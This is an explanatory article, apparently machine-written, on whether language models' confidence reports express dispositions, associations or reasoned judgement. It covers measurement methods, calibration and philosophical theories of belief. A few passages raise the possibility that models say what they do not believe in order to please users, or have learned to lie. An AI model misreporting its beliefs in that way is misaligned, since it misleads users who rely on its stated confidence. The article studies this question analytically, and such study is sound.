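# Do language models' stated beliefs and confidence reflect dispositions or reasoned judgement?

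## Belief, judgement and the ways a model's confidence is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question and then state how confident they are in the answer. Suppose a user asks a model whether Venice or Vladivostok lies further north, and how sure it is. The model correctly answers Venice, and says it is 85% sure. If a knowledgeable friend said this, it would indicate what the friend believes and how firmly. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it indicates anything similar in a model. The 85% might reflect a settled tendency to rely on the answer, a weighing of evidence about the two cities, or only a habit, learned from human writing, of putting certain numbers after certain kinds of question, or it might not reflect anything that should be called confidence.

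### How a model produces its answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of a model that receives the question "Who directed Fight Club?". The program may first pick "David" and then, with "David" added to the text, "Fincher". A stated confidence of 85% is produced in the same way. When a number is due, the model gives some probability to "85", some to "90" and some to "80", and the random pick determines which of them the user reads.

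These probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that the resulting base model continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless replies. The most advanced models also learn to write a reasoning trace before they answer, which in this example might be a few lines recalling the latitudes of the two cities. Writing a trace lets a model solve problems it cannot solve in a single pass, but the trace may not amount to reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that its logical validity can have surprisingly little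 to do with whether the final answer is right.

Saying that the model only predicts the next token does not settle the dispute. Millière and Buckner call the attempt to settle it this way the redescription fallacy. Next-token prediction was the task that shaped the network in pretraining, and a description of that task is not a full description of what the trained network does. In the example, the model assigned a probability to "85", but it is still unclear how it arrived at that probability.

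The word "model" can refer to three things. Strictly, the model is the set of trained weights. An instance is those weights running on one particular text, such as the conversation about Venice, and a persona is the character the model presents there, perhaps a careful and courteous assistant. It is disputed which of these, if any, could hold a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) lists all three as candidates.

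### Belief, judgement and credence

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than everyday speakers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it roughly as the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. Belief in this sense need not involve doubt or reflection, so people believe that they have heads. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, evidence typically produces belief, and belief typically disposes the believer to act as if the thing were true.

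A belief in this sense persists while the believer is thinking about something else. In the Stanford entry's example, Harry believes that plaid ties are hideous, even though the thought seldom occurs to him. A judgement, by contrast, is an event in which someone settles, at a particular time and in the light of reasons, whether something is true or how likely it is. Many philosophers call such events "occurrent beliefs", a term that suggests every judgement is a standing belief brought to mind. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, objects that a person can sincerely judge something to be true without quite believing it. He describes a driver, Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month. Ben realises at once that he must take another route, but he drives to the closed bridge on each of the next two mornings.

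A language model's judgements and beliefs could diverge in the same way. If the model judged that Venice lies further north, it did so during this conversation, perhaps while writing its trace. A belief that Venice lies further north would have to last longer than that, and should affect the model's answer when the user changes the subject and asks, say, which of the two cities has longer midsummer days.

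Belief also comes in degrees. A full belief is either held or not, whereas a credence is a degree of belief, usually given as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The standard interpretation of this number is based on betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. But a higher credence does not always bring full belief. A person with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet fully believe, with a lower credence, that her son is at school. So the model's 85% for Venice could occur with or without a full belief.

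Mentalists and behaviourists also disagree about what a credence is. Mentalists regard credences as real mental states that help cause behaviour, while behaviourists use them to summarise consistent choices and make no claim about what goes on inside. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models use the term in the mentalist sense, because they want insight into how the model works and rarely use consistent choices as their evidence. If that is right, the 85% figure is a claim about the model's mental states and should not be judged only by whether it is a useful warning.

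### Disposition and association

A disposition is a tendency to act, infer or speak in certain ways under certain conditions, whatever produces it. In Schwitzgebel's illustration, a vial of salt dissolving in Lake Erie on 3 July is an occurrence, while the solubility of salt is a disposition, which the salt has even when dry. Someone can know that salt is soluble without knowing any chemistry. Likewise, an observer could establish that a model reliably answers "Venice", corrects users who say otherwise and relies on the point when comparing the two climates, without learning what causes this behaviour.

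To call a response associative is to make a claim about its cause, namely that a learned link led one mental state to bring on another without being taken as a reason for it. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, is salt and pepper, where the thought of one calls up the thought of the other with no intermediate step. Such a link is not a belief about the world. Someone in whom "green" calls up "toucan" has not thereby thought that any toucan is green. Giving someone reasons doesn't break the link either. A diner who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic dish of dried fish, will feel sick at the smell afterwards, and it hardly helps to learn that the fish had been poisoned and that lutefisk itself is harmless. The link weakens through further experience of the right kind, such as smelling lutefisk many times without getting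 sick.

An inference, on the other hand, is a move from one thought to another that we can assess as good or bad reasoning, though theories differ about what else it requires. A model could answer the question about the two cities by either process. In human writing, "Vladivostok" often appears near mentions of Russia, ice and winter, and those associations alone would favour the wrong answer. Recalling the two latitudes and comparing them would be a simple inference, and it would favour the right answer. The model's stated confidence could also come from either process. The model may give that number because sentences about moderately hard geography questions tend to express moderate confidence, or because it recalled one latitude clearly and the other vaguely.

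The fact that models learn from statistical regularities in text does little to settle whether their stated beliefs reflect reasoned judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes associative learning from the mental structure it produces. A child whose father always cooks as soon as he gets home may simply associate his arrival with dinner. She may also form the thought that if he is home, dinner will come soon, and she can reason with that.

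Asking whether a model's reports reflect dispositions or reasoned judgement therefore raises two separate questions, whether the report belongs to a wider pattern of behaviour and what produces that pattern. The lutefisk diner dependably refuses the dish, pushes the plate away and avoids the restaurant, but this pattern rests on association. Ben made a judgement for an excellent reason, but his wider behaviour did not follow it. A model that said 85% and then bet on Venice at matching odds would have shown some of the pattern. Testing whether it had reached a judgement would require a different experiment that changed the evidence and checked whether the number changed to fit.

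### Four ways to measure confidence

**Token probabilities.** An experimenter with access to these can look up the probability that a model gave to the answer "Venice". For an answer of several tokens, the experimenter multiplies their probabilities together and usually corrects for length. Keeling and Street point out that these probabilities attach to tokens, whereas credences attach to propositions. If some of the probability goes to "Venezia" or "It is Venice", the score for "Venice" falls, even without any uncertainty about which city is correct. Rewording the question can also change the score.

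The probability a model gives an answer depends heavily on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given on four sets of questions and measured the length-corrected probability of each fixed answer after different lead-in texts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability. The order of the answers also changed, so the lead-in text did more than rescale the probabilities. The experiment also tested whether token probabilities or stated confidence better indicated correctness. On each of two standard scores, the better measure changed with the lead-in text in 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set.

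**Agreement among samples.** An experimenter can ask a model the same question 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and count the answers. If 85 of them are "Venice", the measured confidence in that answer is 85%. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and the experimenter can group answers that are worded differently but mean the same. However, the count depends on settings that the user controls, especially the temperature, which determines how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens. At temperature T, the odds between any two tokens are their odds at temperature 1, raised to the power 1/T. If "Venice" and "Vladivostok" are the only candidates and "Venice" has a probability of 85% at temperature 1, it comes up 97% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 70% at temperature 2, with the same weights. Keeling and Street suggest that using temperature 1, the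 usual value in training, and sampling from the whole vocabulary would remove the distortion. They add that nobody has yet explained why the resulting frequencies should track a credence. For one-token answers, the frequencies converge on the token probabilities, so repeated sampling adds most when the model writes at some length before it answers.

**Stated confidence.** The experimenter asks the model how confident it is, and the model answers with a number or a phrase. This works on almost any topic, and it is what ordinary users see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the answer depends both on whether the model internally registers its uncertainty and on whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. A poor number may mean a failure at either step. The answer also varies with the phrasing of the request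 and with random sampling, so a model that answered "85" could have answered "80".

**Decisions.** A bet can test whether a model acts on its stated probability. If the model's credence in Venice is 0.85 and it cares only about its expected score, it should risk 5 points to win 1, because its expected gain is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10. It should refuse to risk 6, which would lose it 0.05 on average. Smolin and Wilder use three versions of a decision that such a bettor would treat as identical: an instruction to act when the probability exceeds 33%, a statement that missing a true case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at odds of 2 to 1. Comparing the versions separates the effect of the stakes from that of the wording.

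A model's decisions are an imperfect measure of its confidence because they also depend on other factors. A model that gives an event 60% and turns down a 2-to-1 bet on it looks incoherent, but it might have been trained to avoid gambling or have made a mistake about the odds. Abstention has the same problem. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave several models 1,000 four-option questions, then repeated them with abstention as a fifth option. Their analysis treats abstention as depending on both the model's confidence and a threshold below which it will not answer. They excluded one model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, because it abstained only 4% of the time. That rate is equally consistent with a very confident model and with one that hardly ever declines to answer, even when unsure.

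Each signal can mislead in its own way, so it would be rash to equate any of them with the model's confidence. Smolin and Wilder treat belief as a hidden quantity that shows up, with noise, in many outputs. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this caution some support. It reports that, on mathematics problems, combining stated confidence with agreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones better than either did alone, so each evidently carries some information that the other lacks.

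### Calibration and discrimination

To evaluate any of these measures, researchers collect many answers with a confidence score for each, and mark each answer right or wrong. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If it is perfect, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

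A model that states 70% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and its confidence doesn't help a user find the 30 wrong answers. The table compares this model, A, with two others that also get 70 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
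|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% on 50, 50% on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| C | 99% on 50, 80% on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Calibration error here means expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. B and C rank the questions in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, but C's confidence is far too high. Rescaling the scores easily corrects this without changing the model. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled their models' token probabilities to fit accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions, which improves calibration and leaves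 AUROC unchanged. Rescaling cannot repair A, because its scores do not rank the questions.

Training affects calibration in ways that developers do not always intend. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and later training on instructions and human preferences makes their calibration worse, even when it improves their accuracy. They also checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

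Good calibration does not show how a model arrived at its confidence. If the answers a model gives at 85% are right 85% of the time over thousands of questions, the model may have learned that it gets questions comparing two famous cities right at about that rate, without considering anything specific to Venice. It may have drawn on how strongly its internal activity favoured "Venice". Or it may have weighed what it could recall of the two latitudes. The recorded scores and verdicts could be the same in all three cases. Keeling and Street quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model "could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual". A high AUROC does not show where the confidence came from either, since a model that had only learned which kinds of question are hard would score well above 0.5. Nor does bad calibration show that a model lacks beliefs, since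 overconfident people have beliefs too.

There are four main views of the 85%. On the dispositional view, it expresses a stable tendency to speak, infer and act as though Venice probably lies further north, whatever mechanism produces that tendency. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) defends the associative view that a model, if it thinks at all, probably does so only by association, so the 85% would come from learned links and not from reasons. Others hold that a model can reach a judgement, and that the 85% can result from weighing considerations for and against Venice. Sceptics reply that the 85% expresses no belief, or that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure any belief behind it.

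## The view that a confidence report expresses a disposition

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends the view that belief lies near the surface of a mind. A person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, and will refuse to wear them. She will also feel revolted when she sees a pair, and think less of a friend's taste if he wears them. Schwitzgebel sorts such tendencies into behavioural dispositions, phenomenal dispositions (tendencies to have certain conscious experiences) and cognitive dispositions (tendencies to enter further mental states, such as a new conclusion or intention). Anyone who has this pattern robustly, across many situations, has the belief, whatever else is true of her brain or her past.

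Nobody could list every tendency in the pattern, and each holds only other things being equal. The same woman might keep quiet to spare a friend who has just bought a pair. She might even wear them herself to put off a suitor. Schwitzgebel counts that choice as part of the belief, since it makes sense only for someone who finds them hideous.

He compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but her extraversion consists in the outgoing tendencies themselves, so a creature with the same tendencies and a very different internal structure would be just as extraverted. Likewise, if an alien recoiled from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, never bought a pair except as a joke and looked down on anyone who did, most people would say it found them hideous, whatever the structure of its mind. Many cases fall in between. Ben, who knows that the bridge is closed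 and drives to it anyway, has only part of the profile of someone who believes it is closed, and on this view there is no further fact about what he really believes.

Schwitzgebel also argues that we care what other people believe because we want to know what they will do, feel and conclude. Suppose that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, who has all the same tendencies but a different mental architecture, only "schmelieves" it. A friend choosing birthday presents for them would want a word for what they share, and people would soon use that word the way they now use "believe".

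### Belief with an asterisk

The phenomenal dispositions make this account hard to apply to language models, because it is disputed whether a model could have conscious experiences. A system without any would be at best an in-between believer, in Schwitzgebel's opinion. He therefore introduces a thinner notion, belief*, which leaves consciousness out and keeps the behavioural dispositions, together with the cognitive ones that behaviour can define. A model would believe* that Venice lies further north than Vladivostok if it

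- consistently gave that answer when a user asked directly;
- often relied on the point where it was relevant, as in a question about midsummer daylight;
- rarely denied it, professed ignorance of it, or denied something that plainly follows from it;
- combined it with its other beliefs* to reach obvious conclusions, when these mattered to what it was writing;
- kept all this up unless new evidence appeared.

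In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes eggs to waffles. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in the correct order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On common knowledge, such as the capital of France, he found models stable and good at drawing the obvious inferences. He expected the boundary to move quickly, and both models are now old. Even if newer models do better, the account still requires belief* to be established claim by claim. A model could believe* that Paris is the capital of France and have no belief* about the latitude of Venice, even if it answered questions about both fluently.

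### Degrees of belief as readiness to act

These conditions concern full belief, so a stated confidence of 85% needs a graded counterpart. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had provided one in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He proposed that the degree of a belief is, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He rejected the idea that it is the strength of a feeling of conviction, because people feel hardly anything about what they take for granted, so their firmest beliefs would count among their weakest.

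In his example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right, but could ask someone he sees across the fields. The surer he is of the road, the less far he will walk to check. Suppose that arriving at the right place is worth r to him, arriving at the wrong place is worth w, and the walk to ask subtracts f. Asking then gives him r − f, while carrying on with a credence of p in his road gives him pr + (1 − p)w on average. At the longest walk he would accept, these are equal, so p = 1 − f/(r − w).

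The same calculation would work for a model that could give up points to look up the two latitudes. Suppose a right answer earns 100 points and a wrong one earns nothing. If the most the model would give up for the lookup is 15 points, its credence in Venice is 1 − 15/100, or 0.85.

Offering a bet for money is simpler but less accurate because, as Ramsey saw, a person may enjoy or dislike gambling, and may care less about the hundredth dollar than about the first. For example, a bettor might have a credence of 0.85 that Venice lies further north, and value money at the square root of its amount. A ticket that pays $100 if he is right has an expected value to him of 0.85 × √100 = 8.5, so he would exchange it for $72.25, since √72.25 = 8.5. An experimenter who took that price as a measure of his credence would put it at 0.72.

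Ramsey's solution was to first measure how much the person values each outcome. The experimenter does this using a proposition that the person believes to degree one half and does not otherwise care about, such as that a fair coin will land heads. This bettor is indifferent between $25 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, so he values $25 halfway between nothing and $100. By repeating the procedure on smaller intervals, the experimenter finds that $72.25 lies 85% of the way from nothing to $100 in value, and recovers the right credence.

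The remedy assumes that the person's choices maximise expected value on some scale. If developers have trained a model to turn down every wager, its refusals provide no such scale. Ramsey himself later became less confident that a psychologist could measure a credence. His 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. If that is right, no single bet can establish a credence of 0.85, because the figure describes how one choice fits with many others. If a model's choices are inconsistent, there may be no such figure.

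### Interpretationism

Interpretationist philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole, assuming it is more or less rational. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that very simple creatures could have beliefs in this sense, and that having them requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

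Interpretationists and dispositionalists use much the same evidence. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a language agent, a program built around a language model and a written memory, that planned a Valentine's Day party. Little besides the goal of holding a party would unify the agent's many conversations that day or explain why the party gradually took shape. A dispositionalist would count the same conversations as part of the agent's profile.

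But behaviour reveals beliefs only in combination with desires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. A model's bet that Venice lies further north than Vladivostok is therefore evidence of a high credence only if the model wants to win. If it turned down such a bet at excellent odds, it might think that Vladivostok lies further north, or it might want to lose.

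On his blog, the computer scientist Wilder points out that bizarre enough beliefs and desires could explain any behaviour. He concludes that an interpreter needs a standard of rationality, such as assuming that the agent believes roughly what it should, given its information. Predictability is not a sufficient standard, since a clock is predictable too. A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage provides one precise standard. If an agent's preferences are coherent enough, it acts as though it were maximising expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. Wilder suggests calling that assignment the agent's belief.

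Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* Berger and Dung (2026) say in *Mask or Mind?* that Goldstein and Lederman favour whichever theory of a model's beliefs and desires scores best on a combination of predictive accuracy, precision and tractability. Suppose one interpreter thinks that a model has a credence of 0.85 in Venice and wants as many points as possible. She can predict that it will risk 5 points to win 1, refuse to risk 6, and give up as many as 15 points out of 100 for a lookup. A second interpreter thinks that the model is imitating the way cautious people write about geography. He can predict the number 85, but can predict little about the bets. Her theory is better if the bets come out as she predicted, because it was accurate about more, but its precision doesn't count in its favour if they don't.

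### From the profile to the report

With these pieces in place, the argument that a stated 85% expresses a credence runs as follows.

1. To have a credence of 0.85 in a claim is to have a certain profile of dispositions: to give about that figure when asked, to bet and check accordingly, to draw conclusions with matching confidence, and to revise the figure when evidence comes in.
2. The model has enough of this profile for the claim that Venice lies further north.
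3. So the model has a credence of about 0.85 in that claim.
4. Giving the figure when asked belongs to the profile, so the report manifests the credence, much as dissolving in a lake manifests the solubility of salt.

One worry is that the disposition might be very narrow. A model could tend to write "85%" after moderately hard geography questions and have no related tendencies. Dispositionalists can agree that such a model lacks the credence, because a credence requires a profile of related dispositions and the model has only one habit of speech. It is harder to say how much of the profile a model needs. Schwitzgebel recommends deciding this by the purpose at hand. Someone who wants only a rough warning about unreliable answers may not care how the model bets, but a company that lets a model spend its money should care a lot.

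Some behaviourists would require bodily action, which a model confined to text cannot perform. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who only ever exchanged text could surely have beliefs and desires. Some models also control machinery. Google's PaLM-E can direct a robot arm to pick the right item off a counter when asked for a bag of potato chips. Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents more striking evidence, because they break a large task into parts, write and test programs, and try something else when a plan fails. But they add that such an agent takes its goals from the user's instructions and starts each session with no memory of the last, so it doesn't build up lasting beliefs.

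Post-training raises a different problem, because developers might reward a model for stating numbers that match its accuracy without changing how it bets or what it infers. The fact that training produced the report is not an objection in itself. Schwitzgebel holds that the history of a disposition does not matter, and people also have to learn when to say "about 85%". But if a model says 85% and then bets as though the two cities were equally likely, its dispositions conflict, and it is at best an in-between case of having that credence. Its report would then be a poor guide to its other dispositions, even if it remained an excellent guide to how often the model was right. Goldstein and Levinstein take this kind of fragmentation seriously, citing the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current alignment training produces shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. The second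 premise therefore depends on how far models' decisions match their reports, which has to be tested by experiment.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a slight change in the wording of a question can greatly alter what a model does. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers similarly argues that users interact with "quasi-agents", each tied to the memory of one conversation. Their "quasi-beliefs" are whatever states satisfy an interpretationist definition of belief, whether or not they are real beliefs. The 85% could then express an attitude that lasts as long as the conversation, and an answer of 60% in a new conversation would not contradict it, because it would come from a different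 agent.

Goldstein and Levinstein also raise the possibility that one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied outputs, and that models often say what they do not believe. Models could then still have beliefs, but their reports would not reliably express them. If a model chose its confidence figure to please the user, the user could not learn its credence by asking.

Acting is another difficulty for the dispositional view, because someone playing a geographer on stage could state 85%, bet accordingly and defend the figure against a heckler without having that credence. Berger and Dung describe a GPT model that, when asked what made it anxious, wrote that public speaking made its heart race and its palms sweat. It was evidently not describing itself. They argue that role-play is hard to detect by experiment, since a good enough role-player would by definition behave much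 like the character. Even a belief-like state inside the model might only represent what the character believes.

Dispositionalists have a good answer for human actors. An actor's own dispositions are masked during the performance and reappear when it ends, so he matches the geographer's profile only briefly. Whether this answer helps with a model depends on whether the model ever drops its character. Berger and Dung report Chalmers's view that a model that never does so "realizes" the character and has that character's quasi-beliefs. Calling the behaviour role-play would then not help anyone predict it. Berger and Dung reply that it is unclear how persistent a character has to be, and that people who care about internal mechanisms could still distinguish role-playing a character from realizing it.

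An experimenter could test whether a model's stated confidence is part of a performance. Suppose she tells the model to play a boastful tour guide, who says he is 100% certain about Venice, and then offers the model a bet outside the fiction. If the model bets as someone 85% sure would, the guide's certainty was part of the role. The same test would be harder to run on the assistant persona, because there may be no other character whose bets she could compare with the assistant's stated confidence.

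### Credence as the probability of assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a much more direct measure, which uses only the model's next-token probabilities. They call it the Minimal Assent Connection. The experimenter asks "Is it the case that Venice lies further north than Vladivostok?" and looks up the probability that the model says yes. Since the model might also say "sure" or "indeed", she adds up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, and does the same for all the ways of dissenting. She ignores evasions, such as a remark that the model cannot discuss the matter. The credence is then

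credence = assent ÷ (assent + dissent).

If assent has a total probability of 0.60, dissent 0.10 and evasion 0.30, the model's credence is 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86. The experimenter can approximate this by counting only "yes" and "no".

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out answers such as "I am quite sure that it does" when they calculate a model's credence from its probability of assent. Such answers comment on the model's own state, so counting them would let the model's confidence reports help determine the credence they are supposed to match. With the two measured separately, a model that states 85% confidence when its probability of assent gives a credence of 0.55 is arguably at fault for violating a norm of coherence.

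The formula gives the strength of a belief, provided that the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a model has beliefs after only ordinary pretraining, even if its internal states represent the world. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false, such as that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. A pretrained model's states succeed if they help to predict text, whether or not the states are true. Hofweber and colleagues think that further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for those states and so turn them into beliefs.

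The proposal can assign inconsistent credences when the wording of a question affects the answer more than the facts do. For example, a model with a strong tendency to agree might give assent a probability of 0.60 and dissent 0.30 when asked whether Venice is further north than Vladivostok. It might give the same probabilities when asked whether Vladivostok is further north than Venice. The formula would then yield a credence of 0.67 in each claim, although they cannot both be true.

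Hofweber and colleagues could reply that this model is an incoherent believer, because they regard coherence as something rationality requires of credences, not as part of what a credence is. They expect pretrained models sometimes to give both a claim and its negation more than 50%, having learned from texts that contradict one another. It seems more natural to say that the model has no opinion about the two cities, since swapping their names doesn't change its answer. A dispositionalist can say this, and can check it by looking at the model's bets and at what it infers about daylight. The formula relies on a single form of question, which is a reason to be wary, because Kim and Kang found that the lead-in text can greatly change the probability of an unchanged answer.

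The measure could also fail for a perfectly coherent model. An agent that has a credence of 0.85 in Venice and wants to be right should say yes every time, and expect to be correct 85% of the time. If it said yes at random 85% of the time, it should expect to be correct only 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Training that rewards correct answers would therefore tend to push the probability of "yes" towards 1, even where the appropriate credence was much lower. The formula would then show which answer the model favoured, but little about how strongly. Hofweber and colleagues restrict their account to "revealed belief" and accept that it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

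### The demand for internal states

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think that a belief is an internal state that represents something as being the case and plays the right causal role in the system. They would not accept a profile of behaviour as a substitute. Some of them consider Schwitzgebel's approach unscientific because it ignores the structures that cognitive science studies. He replies that studying those structures tells us how humans or mammals implement belief, whereas a general account of belief should leave room for minds built differently. He also does not think that saying a person acted "because" of a belief implies an inner cause, since we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition.

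Goldstein and Levinstein find much better support for internal representations in language models than for stable dispositions to act. One of their main examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to work out whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model also played equally well in a quarter of the game that its training data had left out, so memorising games could not explain its performance. Goldstein and Levinstein cite further experiments indicating that such internal states affect what models write.

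They consider it an open question whether models have robust dispositions to act, so a model might represent the latitude of Venice accurately and still lack any steady tendency to rely on it. They expect representationalists to settle the matter more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model but have less evidence about its behaviour than they have about human behaviour. Instability is also a problem for representationalists, because an internal state that guided a model's answers under one prompt but not another might not play the role of a belief.

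Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that examining a model's internal states would be enough to establish what it believes. Their main example is acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A model might accept that Venice lies further north because the user has assumed it and going along makes the conversation smoother. Like a belief, this internal state would affect the model's answers, fit with its other states and appear across many topics, and a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones could not distinguish it from a belief. But acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief holds steady across contexts and responds to evidence. Friedman and Duede argue that to find out which attitude the model has, researchers would have to vary the stakes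 and the evidence and observe what it does.

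## The view that language models only associate

Psychologists often test whether a response came from association by changing the evidence and seeing whether the response changes. The associative view of language models relies on this test. The idea that belief itself might come from association is much older.

### From Hume to the modern test

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume asked how believing a claim differs from merely understanding it. Someone who believes that Venice lies further north and someone who doubts it must have the same idea in mind to disagree about it. Hume concluded that the believer conceives the idea in a livelier manner, as a colour can become brighter and remain the same shade. He defined belief as "a lively idea related to or associated with a present impression". For example, someone who sees smoke thinks of fire, and because she has often met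 the two together, the thought is lively enough to be a belief. Repetition can produce belief even without evidence, and Hume remarked that liars come to believe the lies they repeat often enough.

In *Of the Ontology of Belief*, the philosopher Hacker objects that sensations have causes but no grounds. If believing that Venice lies further north were a sensation accompanying the thought, it would be unclear why a map is a good reason to believe it. This is a serious objection to Hume's account of people, because people do hold beliefs for reasons. Someone who thinks language models only associate can accept that a model's answers have causes but no reasons, since their view already implies it.

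Modern theorists define an association partly by what it takes to change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to do so. In extinction, an experimenter repeatedly presents one half of the pair without the other. A dog that salivates at a bell because food used to follow it will gradually stop if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. In counterconditioning, the experimenter attaches the opposite value, for example by repeatedly exposing someone who likes ducks to them in unpleasant circumstances. Reasons do not change an association, as the lutefisk diner found, and even an offer of $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper would not break the link.

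This test has also counted against association. Social psychologists measure implicit attitudes with indirect tests instead of by asking people, and many have treated these attitudes as associations. In one experiment, people read about a man who broke into a building and seemed to ransack it, then learned that he had been saving people from a fire. Their implicit attitude to him immediately changed from negative to positive. Extinction does not produce such an immediate reversal, so the result suggests that something other than a bare association was responsible.

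### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT has no thoughts at all, associative or otherwise. Their argument has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

It follows that ChatGPT does not think, because a thinking ChatGPT would have to be both rational and not rational. In this argument, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its premises, which the thinker believes, entail or support its conclusion.

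They offer the first premise as a generalisation, so it allows for the well-known biases in human reasoning. To support it, they ask us to imagine a being whose beliefs never support one another. They think it would be better to conclude that this being does not think than that it thinks but is extremely irrational.

The second premise depends on what ChatGPT's evidence would be. In Gottlieb and colleagues' account of the argument, any premises that ChatGPT believed would be about statistical patterns among English words. It might conclude that Venice lies further north because it believes that "Venice" usually follows questions like the user's, but this inference would confuse a word with the city it names. If ChatGPT's conclusions were also about words, its inferences might be correct, but it would be thinking only about words.

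This premise is open to doubt, because facts about words can be evidence about the world. A person who had never seen a map but noticed that well-informed writers consistently say Venice is further north would have a good, though indirect, reason to believe them. The model trained on Othello moves also seems to represent the board, not only the order in which moves tend to appear.

Gottlieb and colleagues instead dispute the first premise. They argue that anyone who is irrational in Stoljar and Zhang's sense makes incorrect inferences. Incorrect inferences are still inferences, and making inferences is a way of thinking, so an irrational subject thinks. To support the claim that incorrect inferences are still inferences, they point out that a teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's homework does not conclude that the pupil made no inference. They also argue that this claim holds on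 very different theories of inference.

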